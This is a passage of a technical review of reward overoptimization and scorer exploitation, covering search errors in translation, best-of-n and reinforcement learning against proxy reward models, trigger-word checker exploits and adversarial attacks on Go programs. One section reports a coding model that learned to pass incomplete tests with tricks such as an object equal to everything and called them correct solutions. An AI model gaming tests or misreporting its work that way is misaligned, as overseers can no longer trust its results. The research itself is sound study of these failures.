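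Translation systems normally look for a high-scoring output with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations at each step and drops the rest, so it can miss the highest-scoring translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that always finds it. Each added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so extending a partial translation can only lower its score. The program therefore stops extending any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far, which makes exact search feasible, though slow.

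They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality by BLEU, which compares the output with human translations.

| Search | BLEU | Highest-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one partial translation) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The empty translation had the highest probability for more than half the sentences, and for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). A larger and better network still ranked it first for 25.8% of sentences.

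An output can win this way without a high probability. If a network gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 beats it. The network may have spread nearly all the remaining probability over thousands of acceptable wordings, each too improbable to win. Sampling from this network would produce an empty translation once in 1,000 sentences, while exact search would produce one every time. Because the network ranks the empty translation first but gives it little probability, sampling or averaging would limit the damage here, as in the burst-pipe example.

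The scorer failed mainly when comparing translations of different lengths. When Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search match the length that beam search had chosen, the two methods had the same BLEU score on the sentences tested. Excluding only very short outputs didn't solve the problem, because exact search then favored translations that were longer but still too short. Dividing the log-probability by the length gave outputs of about the right length, but their quality was still slightly below that of ordinary beam search.

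Greedy search and beam search of width 10 never returned an empty translation, so a developer who judged the network by its usual output would have had no reason to suspect the problem. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows the problem emerging gradually as the beam widens, with BLEU peaking at a width of 10 and translations becoming too short beyond that. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) also describes the empty translation as a common top-scoring output. To check whether other highly ranked outputs were also bad, it developed an exact search that returns the top-ranked outputs rather than only the first.

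A network that ranks hypotheses internally could have a similar hidden fault. Its answers would pass tests as long as its internal search was weak, and the fault would appear only when training or extra computation made the search more thorough.

### When more search keeps helping

Explicit search often works well, and the quality of the scorer makes a large difference. In Huang and colleagues' theory, best-of-n must eventually get worse for some imperfect scorers. They also tested best-of-n with four reward models. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, proposed the candidates, and the program chose among 8,192 of them. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with a single unselected answer.

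| Scorer | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU (math and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH, so the OASST results on those two could be zero. The other three scorers produced gains even at 8,192 candidates. These figures compare the end of the curve with its start, so accuracy may have peaked earlier. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 3-billion-parameter scorer did better on MATH than the largest one. The collapse that Yu, Wu and Block reported also occurred with OASST, so it shows what happens with a weak scorer.

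*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) makes the clearest case for more search. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large general language model from Google, was both proposer and scorer. It wrote 200 solutions to each problem and judged each one 50 times, and the average verdict was the solution's score. If several solutions came within 0.05 of the top score, the model compared them in pairs.

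On 15 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a single attempt solved one, choosing the most common of 200 answers solved four, and this search solved eight. On 140 reasoning problems from LiveBench, the three methods solved 63, 75 and 97. Each figure comes from one run, so the small AIME differences are uncertain. Accuracy was still rising at 200 solutions.

To see whether the extra wrong answers in a larger pool misled the scorer, Zhao and colleagues looked only at problems where at least one candidate was correct. Accuracy on those problems also rose with the number of candidates. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to include a correct solution that is well written and therefore easy to verify. In Yano and Ishibashi's terms, the best-scoring correct answers increasingly outscored the best-scoring incorrect ones.

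On one AIME problem, a good scorer could pick out the correct solution even though the proposer found it only once. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution scored 0.98, the most common wrong answer 0.36, and the best-scoring wrong answer 0.76.

The scorer was frozen here, as it was in the experiments where search failed, but it judged answers differently. A general model that reads the reasoning can find a specific mistake, while a small reward model may respond mostly to the style of the answer. Averaging 50 verdicts removes much of the random error, and comparing solutions helps locate disagreements. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time. The same model also wrote the solutions, so it may miss the same errors when judging that it makes when writing. With 200 candidates, the search may not have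 reached the wrong solutions that exploit these weaknesses.

All these networks are small or old by 2026 standards. Stronger scorers would probably move the turning point further out, but the translation results are a reason not to assume it would disappear. The better translation network had fewer empty winners, but an empty translation still scored highest for a quarter of sentences.

### What the experimenters controlled

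In all of these studies, the scorer stayed the same however often the search exploited it. Training could correct a scorer inside a network, but only if the overrated candidate comes up during training. Translation networks learn to predict the words of human translations, and their training doesn't include a search for their own highest-scoring output. The empty translation could therefore remain overrated even though the same network proposed and scored translations.

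Best-of-n also draws its candidates independently, while candidates inside a network would all come from the same activations and might be near-duplicates. If 64 internal candidates fell into 8 groups of near-duplicates, selecting among them would be about as strong as best-of-8. Guided search doesn't draw its candidates independently, and exact search doesn't sample at all. Exact search uses the scores to decide where to look, so it reaches the empty translation without having to sample it by chance. An internal search that used its ratings the same way could find overrated candidates with far fewer comparisons than best-of-n needs.

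The experimenters also chose how much to search, and they deliberately went past the useful point. Developers of translation systems could stop near a beam width of 10, where quality peaked. Training might similarly keep a network from searching too much on familiar inputs, since it reinforces whatever amount of internal comparison gives the best results on the training data. But the right amount depends on the input. In Yu, Wu and Block's experiments, searching over 512 candidates with the same scorer lowered the GSM8K score by about 8 points but eliminated nearly all correct answers on BigBench-Hard. A network that had learned how much to compare on problems like those in GSM8K could therefore search far too much on problems like those in BigBench-Hard.

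## Experiments where the same pressure is trained into the weights

Best-of-n must finish every candidate before returning one, so it is slow and uses a lot of compute. Developers therefore often train a network to give the answers the search would have chosen. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a case from spoken dialogue, where generating several complete replies would delay a live conversation too long. The developers scored the system's past replies with a learned value model and sampled alternatives to the worst ones. They then trained the network to prefer the highest-scoring candidates to the lowest-scoring. *BOND* (2024) more directly trains a network to reproduce the whole output distribution of best-of-n.

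Training the same pressure into the weights amortizes the search, so the network answers without comparing candidates. But training may also have passed the scorer's errors into the weights. If so, exploits found by explicit search could predict a network's failures even when the network doesn't search.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same scorer

Reinforcement learning is the most common way to train a network against a scorer. The network generates answers, the scorer rates them, and each update makes highly rated answers more likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same frozen scorers.

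Gao and colleagues needed a measure of true quality, but human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements involved. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Each optimizer used only a small model's rating, the proxy score. The gold model's rating of the same answers, the gold score, showed whether the answers had really improved. The proposer was a GPT-3-type language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

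In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization got stronger. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting network:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting network. $\alpha$ reflects how much the early optimization helps, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the scorer's errors reduce the gain. Under these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence, so its decline is more gradual.

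Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

These curves are averages, and individual questions can behave differently. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole that scored well on both.

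Larger scorers were more robust to both optimizers, with $\beta$ falling smoothly as they grew. Increasing the proposer from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made surprisingly little difference, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger proposer started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

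Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. This is partly because best-of-n is unusually efficient. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) measures efficiency by how often the scorer prefers a method's answer to a fresh one from the proposer. The scorer prefers the best-of-n answer $n/(n+1)$ of the time, and no other method with the same divergence can beat that rate by as much as one percentage point.

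Reinforcement learning can also increase KL divergence through changes that don't affect either score. Suppose a network uses two equally good synonyms half the time each, and training happens to make it always use the first. This adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the divergence. Ten such independent changes add 6.9, more than the 5.9 from a best-of-1,000 search, without making any answer better or worse. The opposite can also happen when a small, targeted change makes a rare overrated answer common. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the strength of different optimizers.

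The two optimizers looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning needed a larger proxy gain at first to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n. So searching against a scorer seems to predict roughly what happens when a developer trains a network against the same scorer, at least when the two are compared at the same proxy score. It can't predict the divergence at which the trained network will start to get worse.

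Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting network. In these experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and the gold score at a given divergence didn't improve. (Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.)

Independent Gaussian errors would not make the average gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, a scorer that has learned to give longer answers higher scores may keep doing so well past the length at which answers stop improving.

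The gold model is a weak point in the design. It has the same architecture as the scorers and may share some of their errors, which would make the scorers look more reliable than they are. Comparing the scorers with the gold model also can't show where the gold model's own scores differ from people's judgments.

### Over-optimization without a separate scorer

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. The developer starts with pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and trains the network to raise its probability relative to the other. Mathematically, the network now contains an implicit scorer,

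$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the network being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds the two together. An answer has a high implicit score if training has made it more probable.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of $\lambda$, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. As KL divergence increased, summary quality rose and then fell for all three methods. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs that allowed a large divergence peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated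 most readily, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fit these results well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape they had found for best-of-n, fit about equally well, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence of which process produced it.

The cause may also be different. Training was offline, meaning it used a fixed set of answers and no scorer rated new answers from the network. Rafailov and colleagues argue that such data constrains the network's probabilities too little. In their simplest example, there are three possible answers, and the data contains one judgment that the first is better than the second and one that the second is better than the first. If the starting network gives those two answers equal probability, the training objective requires only that they stay equal. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy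 it, but so do 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99, even though nobody has judged the third answer.

They also trained a small recurrent network on an artificial task with a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, while the two sequences in the data became less probable.

An answer that becomes common because nothing in the data made it less likely is closer to a generalization error than to an exploit. Neither the network nor the training program selected it from a set of rated candidates. A rise and fall in quality is therefore not enough to show that a network exploits a scorer, let alone that it searches.

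### Random errors and errors with a trigger

A reward model's mistakes are hard to catalogue. Scoring errors are easier to study when a program marks each answer right or wrong, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common method for training language models in math and programming. An experimenter can then add known errors to a correct checker and observe what the network learns.

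*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than how often they occur. Random errors are equally likely for any two answers that are both right or both wrong, whereas systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as a particular word, that a network can learn to produce.

An invented example shows how different the results can be. Suppose a network answers 10% of questions correctly, and a checker rejects a random 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. In the first case, the wrong answers it accepts are random. In the second, they are exactly the ones that contain a certain word, which never appears in correct answers. A developer trains the network to reproduce the accepted answers, then repeats the process with the same checker. The table gives the share of correct answers after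 each round.

| Wrong answers accepted | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% | 97% |
| If they contain the word | 10% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 19% |

After one round, the two cases are the same, and the network does as well as an explicit search that returns the first accepted answer. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about best-of-n, that one round of imitation makes a network only as good as the search it imitates. Over further rounds, random errors average out, because a wrong answer that passed by luck will probably fail next time, while a correct one will probably pass again. An explicit search can't benefit from this, so its success rate stays at 31%. When the error depends on a word, the wrong answers pass every time and gradually replace the correct ones.

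In actual training, each update compares several answers to the same question, so any reward that correct and wrong answers receive equally cancels out. What remains is the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers,

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-},$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and $\rho^{-}$ the share of correct answers it rejects. In the random case above, $J$ is 0.6, so the network should learn in the right direction but more slowly. At zero there is nothing to learn from, and below zero training favors wrong answers.

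Experiments mostly support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the reward on 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on a set of math problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when the experimenters flipped 30%, which the formula doesn't explain. Another study, which used a fixed training budget and a penalty for divergence, found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Random errors therefore tend to delay learning, though the delay can become a permanent loss.

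The clearest evidence on systematic errors comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

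Both networks changed their usual answers beyond adding the word. The first learned to open with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly all its answers contained the word, they received the same reward, so training had nothing left to improve. The second learned to write Python-like code, which nobody ran, followed by a made-up result. Training rewarded this more than the ordinary working that led to correct sums, so the network lost the ability to do them.

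Checkers that rejected correct answers did less harm. When one rejected correct answers in a common format, the networks stopped using that format and then learned about as well as usual.

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when false acceptances were very rare at the start. Multiplying the extra reward for answers with the trigger by the trigger's initial frequency gave a better predictor. When the checker accepted the trigger only half the time, the network didn't learn to exploit it.

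Similar failures occur with scorers that nobody deliberately damaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept phrases that usually introduce reasoning. For a network trained against this judge, 94% of outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. Training thus made an empty answer the network's normal response, whereas in machine translation it took an exact search to find the overrated empty output.

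An error does much less harm if the network can't learn to trigger it. In a set of programming problems with incomplete tests, some faulty programs passed and raised the training reward. But they did not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The faults may have been too varied for the network to learn a general way of producing them.

These results come from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a network, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used math problems. Few of the networks had more than 32 billion parameters. The difference between random and exploitable errors has a simple explanation and appears in several kinds of experiment, so it will probably hold more widely, though the exact thresholds may not.

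### Whether the network learns to model its evaluator

A network could learn the "Certainly" habit without representing anything about the scorer. More capable networks might learn what the scorer accepts and use that knowledge to choose their answers. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for networks able to manipulate a scorer this way, but their own models were too weak to test this.

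Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such knowledge in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a language model for programming. They trained it with an incomplete set of tests that a program could exploit in three ways, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to everything. They measured true success with a complete set of tests that they never used in training. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and below 10% on the complete ones.

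Beigi and colleagues measured three abilities: judging whether a program solves the task, predicting whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and explaining how it could pass without solving the task. At many points during training, they gave the network the same programming problems and finished solutions and asked it questions that tested each ability. Two other language models graded its answers from 0 to 5. They also recorded the network's activations just before it answered, and looked for directions in them that distinguished answers with high grades from answers with low ones.

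The success rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, while the rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The three abilities appeared in order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103, each a few steps after the corresponding signal in the activations. Hacks reached a quarter of the network's programs at about step 164.

The answers to these questions also helped predict how often the network would hack later. When fewer than 5% of its programs were hacks but it scored high on all three abilities, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37%. When 15% to 30% were already hacks but it scored low, the later rate was 25%.

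So a model of the evaluator seems to precede frequent hacking, but not necessarily the first hacks. In one example from step 40, well before its ability to explain hacks had passed the threshold, the network submitted the object that is equal to everything and described it as a correct solution. But by step 140, the network wrote in its reasoning that this failed the task but would pass the tests. It may have found the trick by trial and error during training and learned to explain it later. The questions also gave a strong hint, since one was explicitly about whether a program could pass a limited evaluator despite failing the task.

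Beigi and colleagues got better evidence that the network used this knowledge by removing the three directions from its activations. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on programming problems with no evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing the directions also reduced partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures, so it didn't simply turn hacks into honest solutions.

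Size made a large difference. The table shows the share of hacks for which the network scored high on all three abilities, and how often it produced hacks itself.

| Parameters | High on all three abilities | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

This looks like a threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but three sizes are too few to locate it precisely. The smallest network may also have been too weak to find the tricks, leaving it little chance to learn about them. The two measures can also differ, as in an instruction-trained Llama model that scored 82% on the abilities but had a hack rate of only 48%.

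If the activations represent what the evaluator will accept, the network has something like an internal scorer that shares the external evaluator's errors. Internal search would also require several candidates for that scorer to rate. The experiment didn't look for them, since each question concerned a single finished program that the experimenters supplied. The network could also write out its reasoning before answering, so it could compare options in text without any search inside a single pass.

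### What AlphaZero networks retain from search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, deliberately trains search results into a network. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to explore the game. Training then shifts the network's suggestions toward the moves that the search visited most. A developer can later weaken the search and see how much of the search's earlier behavior remains.

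Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a small-scale version of this experiment in *When Search Teaches Style*. Their networks played Gomoku (five in a row) on a 9×9 board and Go on a full 19×19 board. The researchers added a module to the search that recognized urgent tactical moves, such as blocking an opponent about to win, and restricted the search to those moves. The module's output never went directly into the network, so it could influence the weights only through the moves the search explored and the games that followed.

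Li and colleagues switched the module on or off separately for training and testing. The table shows how often the system made a necessary defensive move.

| Game | Module never on | On in training only | On in testing only | On in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 13.8% | 26.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Go | 0.6% | 33.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The networks had learned part of the preference. Training with the module added 12.6 points in Gomoku and 33.2 in Go even after the module was removed, but switching it back on added another 73.7 and 65.8 points, respectively. The networks learned almost as much from a gentler version, which favored urgent moves without ruling out the others.

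Even with the module off, the system still searched 32 lines of play before each move. In Go, the probability that the network itself gave to sound tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24%. In Gomoku, it rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, yet the system found nearly twice as many defenses. Li and colleagues think that training reordered moves that were already plausible and that the remaining search amplified the difference. The Gomoku result therefore overstates what the network would do without search.

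Most of the gain disappeared on unfamiliar boards. In one Gomoku run, with the module off, the network trained with it found 47 of 271 defenses in positions similar to those from training, while the network trained without it found none. In positions with new tactical patterns, they found 67 and 48 of 1,500. With the module on, every network found 1,461 of these, so the positions were not unreasonably hard. The network seems to have learned familiar patterns rather than the rule the module applied.

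These players were weak, and their Go training used only about 1,300 games. Stronger players might absorb much more. The preference was also correct, so the experiment doesn't directly show how networks store a scorer's mistakes. But training has no separate way of storing mistakes, so a consistent error in the search could well leave a similar trace, strong on familiar inputs and weak on new ones.

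### Stored errors and internal search

Amortization tends to keep errors that recur with a feature the network already sometimes produces, such as the word "python" or an empty answer. Errors that are random across answers mostly average out over many updates. An error on one very unusual answer may never enter the weights, because training has to sample that answer before it can reward it.

Explicit search therefore exaggerates the harm that random rating errors do in a trained network, since a search that keeps the top-scoring candidate favors those rated too high by chance each time. It can also understate the harm from systematic errors, because repeated training can make a rare overrated answer the network's usual response.

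None of this requires the trained network to search. The training code compared "Certainly" answers with others by rating several answers to each question, then updated the weights. Afterward, the network could begin every answer with "Certainly" without representing any alternative.

Training can produce even flexible exploitation. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three tricks that worked on their tests, their network moved to the remaining one over the next few dozen training steps. When they switched to the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, although the network could still explain the tricks when asked. After they restored the faulty tests, hacks became frequent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The network had kept knowledge that sped up relearning, but nobody told it that the tests had changed, and each shift in behavior came with further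 training.

With the weights fixed, a stored habit and an internal search would respond differently to a new situation. The habit should reappear where the input resembles the training examples and fade elsewhere, as the AlphaZero defenses did. A network that rated several candidate answers internally could instead pick one it overrated, even if training had never rewarded that kind of answer. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need to find such an answer, show that the network had represented alternatives to it, and change the output by altering the candidates' internal ratings.

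## Systems whose proposer and scorer are trained together

A frozen scorer can't adapt when a proposer exploits it. But a network that ranks hypotheses internally would probably have learned its proposer and scorer in the same training run, with each adapting to the other. This co-training can either remove exploits or hide them.

Training the proposer and scorer together removes exploits when something outside the two checks the proposals. Suppose the scorer overrates burst pipes, so the proposer learns to suggest them. If somebody then digs up the pipes and finds them intact, training can lower the rating. The proposer's tendency to suggest overrated candidates helps, because it directs the checks to the scorer's errors. In the earlier calculation, five rounds of best-of-8 against a frozen scorer raised an overrated proposal from 0.001% of the output to 28%. A developer who checked 10,000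 proposals at each stage would expect to find 0.1 cases at the start, 0.8 after one round, 6 after two and 51 after three. After three rounds the bad proposal would still make up only 0.5% of the output, so training could correct the scorer well before the mistake became common.

Without such a check, the scorer learns only from its own ratings and the proposer's output. The proposer suggests burst pipes because they score well, nothing corrects the score, and the agreement between the two parts looks like accuracy. Even a perfect check will miss an error if the proposer never suggests the overrated candidate during training.

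### Go programs and the positions they never practised

Go suits co-training about as well as any domain could, because the rules decide who has won. Two players place black and white stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. It uses search results to train its policy, which suggests moves, and the outcomes of the games to train its value function, which estimates the chance of winning.

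If KataGo's value estimate is too high for some kind of position, its search should steer self-play games into such positions, and the resulting losses should lower the estimate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore expected self-play to have removed any exploit that was easy to find. To look for remaining exploits, they trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

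The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The second adversary, which took 14% of KataGo's training computation, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It still lost to human amateurs, so it had found a weakness in KataGo without becoming a good player. The table shows how the second adversary did as KataGo searched more positions before each move.

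| Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already far stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

More search reduced the damage here, whereas in best-of-n it makes exploits more common. This is probably because a tree search plays out the moves that follow, so it can find the capture and revise its rating, while best-of-n only compares fixed ratings. But the search still uses the value network to rate the position where each line of play stops. If the capture lies beyond that point, the network's error carries over into the search's rating. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often changed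 its estimate only one move before the capture.

The game results used to train the value estimate can also leave its errors uncorrected. KataGo plays both sides in self-play, so if it misjudges an endangered ring as safe, neither side attacks it. The result then appears to confirm that the ring was safe. The training label correctly records who won, but it doesn't reliably predict the result against a player who knew how to attack.

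KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two others. In one, a copy of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new copy, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each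 defended program.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The transformer is a weaker player that needs about 32,768 positions to reach the level of top humans, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.)

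In the nine-round contest, each defender soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, given enough search, and could usually beat earlier adversaries too. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the final defender, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The new adversary won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defence made attacks require more computation and succeed less often against deep search, but it did not remove the weakness.

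Most of the new attacks still used rings, but varied the ring's size and the stones inside it in ways that matter little to a human defender. The network seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring can be captured. One adversary instead led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating a position prevented KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

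Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. An opponent with the same strengths and blind spots gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a plain convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, starting 720 games from positions with a ring already on the board. The original adversary beat the plain network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24%. Both networks had learned from a million human games rather than self-play, so self-play can't be the whole explanation. However, the networks were fairly small, and strong human players may also rarely produce such rings. The mixed network's better result is also hard to interpret, because Ju and colleagues used the existing adversary,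 and KataGo too had looked safe until somebody trained a new adversary.

These errors had long been present, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them before, even though players had used KataGo heavily since 2019. KataGo's strong average play did not reveal them, because neither self-play nor ordinary opponents led it to the positions whose value it badly misjudged. Only an opponent trained to exploit KataGo reached those positions.

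### Actors that climb their critics' errors

Reinforcement learning for simulated robots often relies on a proposer and a scorer known as the actor and the critic. The actor takes the robot's current state and returns an action, such as how hard to turn each joint. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow an action, counting later rewards slightly less. Training adjusts the actor in whatever direction most raises the critic's estimate. It also moves the critic's estimate toward the target

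$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward the robot has just received, $s'$ is the state it reached, $a'$ is the action the actor would choose there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. Only $r$ comes from outside the critic, and the rest of the target is the critic's own estimate. Because training reuses stored experience, the robot may never have tried $a'$ in that state.

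Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed why the critic's estimates end up too high. Let $A$ be the actor after one small step in the direction the critic recommends, and $B$ the actor after a small step in the direction that the true values would recommend. With $\hat{Q}$ for the critic's average estimate and $Q$ for the true average,

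$$\hat{Q}(A) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(B) \;\ge\; Q(B) \;\ge\; Q(A).$$

The outer inequalities hold because, for a small enough step, each direction is the best by its own standard. The middle inequality holds if we assume that the critic doesn't underestimate $B$ on average. The critic's estimate for the actor it has trained is therefore at least as high as that actor's true value.

The argument that an actor will exploit its critic's errors is close to the proof of the optimizer's curse, except that the actor doesn't choose from a list of candidates. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate, which moves it partly toward better actions and partly toward actions the critic overrates. After training, the actor outputs one action without comparing it with others, but that action may still be an exploit it learned during training.

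Each overestimate also enters the next target. If every update adds an error of 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the errors along the chain add up to $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. Fujimoto and colleagues tested for this effect in DDPG, a leading actor-critic method of the time, on two simulated walking and hopping robots. They compared the critic's estimates with the rewards the robots then collected, and found clear overestimation during a million steps of training. When a robot tries an overrated action and does badly, the real rewards help correct the critic's estimate. But each reward directly corrects only one step, while the actor keeps moving to new actions whose later consequences only the critic has estimated.

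The usual remedy is a second critic. In an older method, Double Q-learning, one estimate chooses the action and the other rates it, which removes the bias if their errors are independent. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this helped but wasn't enough. Their two critics learned from the same stored experience and appeared in each other's targets, so they shared some errors. They therefore used the lower of the two ratings,

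$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big).$$

Suppose an action is worth 10. If the critics' estimates are 14 and 11, the target uses 11, which removes most of the error. If the estimates are 14 and 13, the target uses 13, and the error they share remains.

Taking the minimum also creates the opposite bias, because the lower of two noisy ratings tends to be too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this bias because the actor avoids underrated actions, so it doesn't reinforce the error as it does with overrated ones.

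An agent loses reward when it avoids a good action. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning for Continous Control Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes small artificial tasks in which a slight change determines whether overestimation or underestimation does more harm. Overestimation can be better when the actions with the most uncertain values also bring high rewards, because it leads the actor to try them.

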